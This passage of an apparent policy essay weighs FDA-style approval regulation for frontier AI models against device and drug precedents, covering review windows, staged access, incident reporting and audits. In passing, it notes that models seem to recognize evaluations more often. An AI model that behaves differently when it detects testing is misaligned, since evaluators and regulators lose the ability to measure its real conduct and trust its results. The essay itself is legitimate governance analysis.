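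Carpenter and Ezell advocate approval regulation, but they warn that it belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", which AI doesn't fit well. They also worry that regulators will set standards as if future harms could be no worse than past ones.

*Certified Safe* grades 12 practical problems with its own plan and rates five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work:

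- stopping developers from secretly using unapproved models
- writing a complete list of safety requirements
- proving that a model meets them
- deciding which models to cover as training gets cheaper
- keeping the process fast enough

The second and third make up nearly all of an approval agency's job. Progress on them since 2024 has been mixed. Evaluators can now measure hacking ability fairly well, but models seem to recognize tests more often.

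### The strongest objections

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, argues that delay causes deaths that nobody counts. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and related delays.

The example supports fast decisions, but it exaggerates the harm a short model review would do. Three years is about 36 times as long as 30 days, and people can keep using the previous model while they wait. The essay is more convincing about long reviews. Models often last only 10 to 15 months by its account, so a 90-day review would equal 20 to 30 percent of a model's lifetime.

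Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a government certificate would create at most a false sense of security, because a drug's risks are measurable, while a model can fail in ways that even its developer can't predict. People do misread certificates, for example by taking 510(k) clearance as proof that a device benefits patients. But a test can be useful without ruling out every failure, and a permit could state which dangers reviewers tested for instead of declaring the model safe.

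Lyons would rely more on lawsuits and on companies' own incentives, and points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a government mandate. Rogers's device results give some support for relying on liability, but less for small companies, which can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. *Certified Safe* similarly argues that the worst harms from AI could exceed what even a large developer could pay, and adds that negligence is hard to prove when models are so poorly understood.

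Critics also expect approval to protect large companies. *Certified Safe* rates this problem as shallow because few small firms train frontier models and the government could subsidize those that do. That seems too optimistic. A review that cost as much as an average 510(k), about $24 million, would add 16 percent to the cost of a $150 million training run, which a large developer could afford. But *Certified Safe* also cites a forecast that a model with the same capabilities will cost only $1 million to train by 2028, and the review would then cost 24 times as much as the training. The regulator could raise its threshold to spare small developers, but then models once considered dangerous enough to review would go unreviewed.

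Regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees, is harder to judge. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that capture could come with "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcement of existing laws. The device record includes at least one counterexample. After a public comment period, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, which would have favored companies that already had a clearance.

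Regulatory capture is probably easier when outsiders can't see the rules. Stan reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI because it expects capture and political favoritism. But it considers the current informal system worse in some ways, because a formal one would at least require published reasons and allow appeals.

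The administration has also considered an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private organization that supervises US stockbrokers under government oversight. A similar body for AI could probably hire experts more easily than a government agency, but it might also depend more on the companies it judged.

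The most serious objection to slow approval may be that it delays defensive uses of a model, which can make people less safe. According to Scientific American, Mozilla says its Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed. Each month of delay leaves flaws like these open longer. The magazine adds that if the government can withdraw the best models overnight, companies outside the US may turn to weaker tools or Chinese systems.

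The June export controls show how this can happen. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, calls them the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. Security experts asked the Commerce Department in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that other models had similar abilities (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that broad restrictions could also split security teams that include foreign staff. A recall doesn't have to cut off defenders in this way. Hospitals using BrainFlag could keep the software and install a patch.

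### Review designs and the device evidence

A government could adopt parts of device regulation without creating a full approval agency. The judgments below are inferences from devices and, in places, drugs. Nobody has tested these designs on frontier models.

| Design | Device and drug evidence | Main doubt about applying it to models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review window | Supports it with enough staff, opposes it without | Reviewers may need to invent new tests |
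| Clock that stops when evidence is missing | Supports it weakly | A government could use pauses to delay a disfavored company |
| Minimum evidence before review starts | Supports requiring evidence, silent on when | No agreed minimum exists |
| Staged access | Supports it if someone records the results | Early users could leak access |
| Permission that lapses without later data | Supports it, with doubts about enforcement | It can't work for published weights |
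| Mandatory incident reports | Supports them | Reports don't give a failure rate |
| Independent audits | Supports outside checks of product tests, silent on company audits | Auditors need deep access |

The drug record supports deadlines that come with money for more reviewers, but not rushing decisions at the end of the year. A 30-day window for models therefore looks reasonable if testers have enough staff, but risky if several developers submit models in the same week.

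What happens when a regulator misses its deadline also matters. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Automatic permission after a missed deadline may be acceptable for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw, but it would be reckless for a highly capable model with published weights.

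Pausing the review clock lets a regulator keep a deadline without having to judge a product on inadequate tests. The holds that the FDA described when it refused Harrison.ai's petition show that reviewers often want more evidence, but they don't show how many patients this protects. For frontier models, reviewers should have to list what is missing and restart the clock when the developer supplies it. Otherwise the government could extend a 30-day review indefinitely.

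A minimum standard would keep incomplete submissions out of the review queue. AI devices without reported validation had more recalls, which gives some support for requiring tests, although confounding may explain much of the difference. No device study compares checking for this evidence before review with requesting it during review.

A reasonable minimum for a frontier model would be to test the version the developer plans to release, both with and without its safeguards. Under the EU code, developers are already expected to give outside evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. The early version of Mythos Preview showed that the choice of version matters.

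Staged access could largely answer the objection that slow approval delays defense, because defenders could get a model first. The stent study suggests that early use can be very valuable if people learn from it, but European doctors mostly couldn't because they lacked records of outcomes. Each stage therefore needs someone to collect results and someone with the power to stop the next stage.

The device evidence doesn't cover leaks. If each of 50 early partners had a 1 percent chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent, so the choice of partners matters a good deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the US process has no public criteria for choosing them and recommends that the government publish some.

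Studies of breakthrough devices and cancer drugs have come in late, which supports penalizing companies for missing data, for example by withdrawing permission to sell. The EU postponed its deadlines for device certificates, which suggests that regulators may not enforce such a penalty. A three-year permit would also outlast most frontier models, so it would make more sense to tie permission to events than to a fixed term. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the argument that a model is safe as something its developer must keep revising, for example when someone discovers a new jailbreak. A permit for a hosted model could lapse unless the developer showed within a month of such an event that its safeguards still worked.

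Incident reports probably have the clearest support, since they can reveal faults that no test before sale would have found. But reports on AI devices often lack basic details. The EU code asks for more, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. It also sets short deadlines for a first report:

| Serious incident involving a model | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's role |
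|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Device makers normally have 30 days to report, but they must report some malfunctions even when nobody gets hurt. The EU code covers near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident, so early warnings like the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May might go unreported.

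In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see evidence like this as a way to avoid both regulating too early, when the rules may be wrong, and regulating too late, which leaves people exposed. They favor laws like California's, under which developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. Regulators would have to avoid ranking developers by their number of reports, though, because those that report most diligently would look the most dangerous.

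The FDA's holds also support having outsiders check a developer's tests, even when the developer has a good record. Their independence matters, but under the current US process the director of the NSA both sets the hacking threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors because these centers don't depend on developers' money. It accepts that this would take more time.

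The medical device record contains no good evidence on annual audits of whole companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company audit can't replace tests of each new product, but it can cover things that a test of one model can't, such as internal use and how staff respond to warnings. An auditor who had seen OpenAI's security alerts in June could have asked why the hacking tests were still running.
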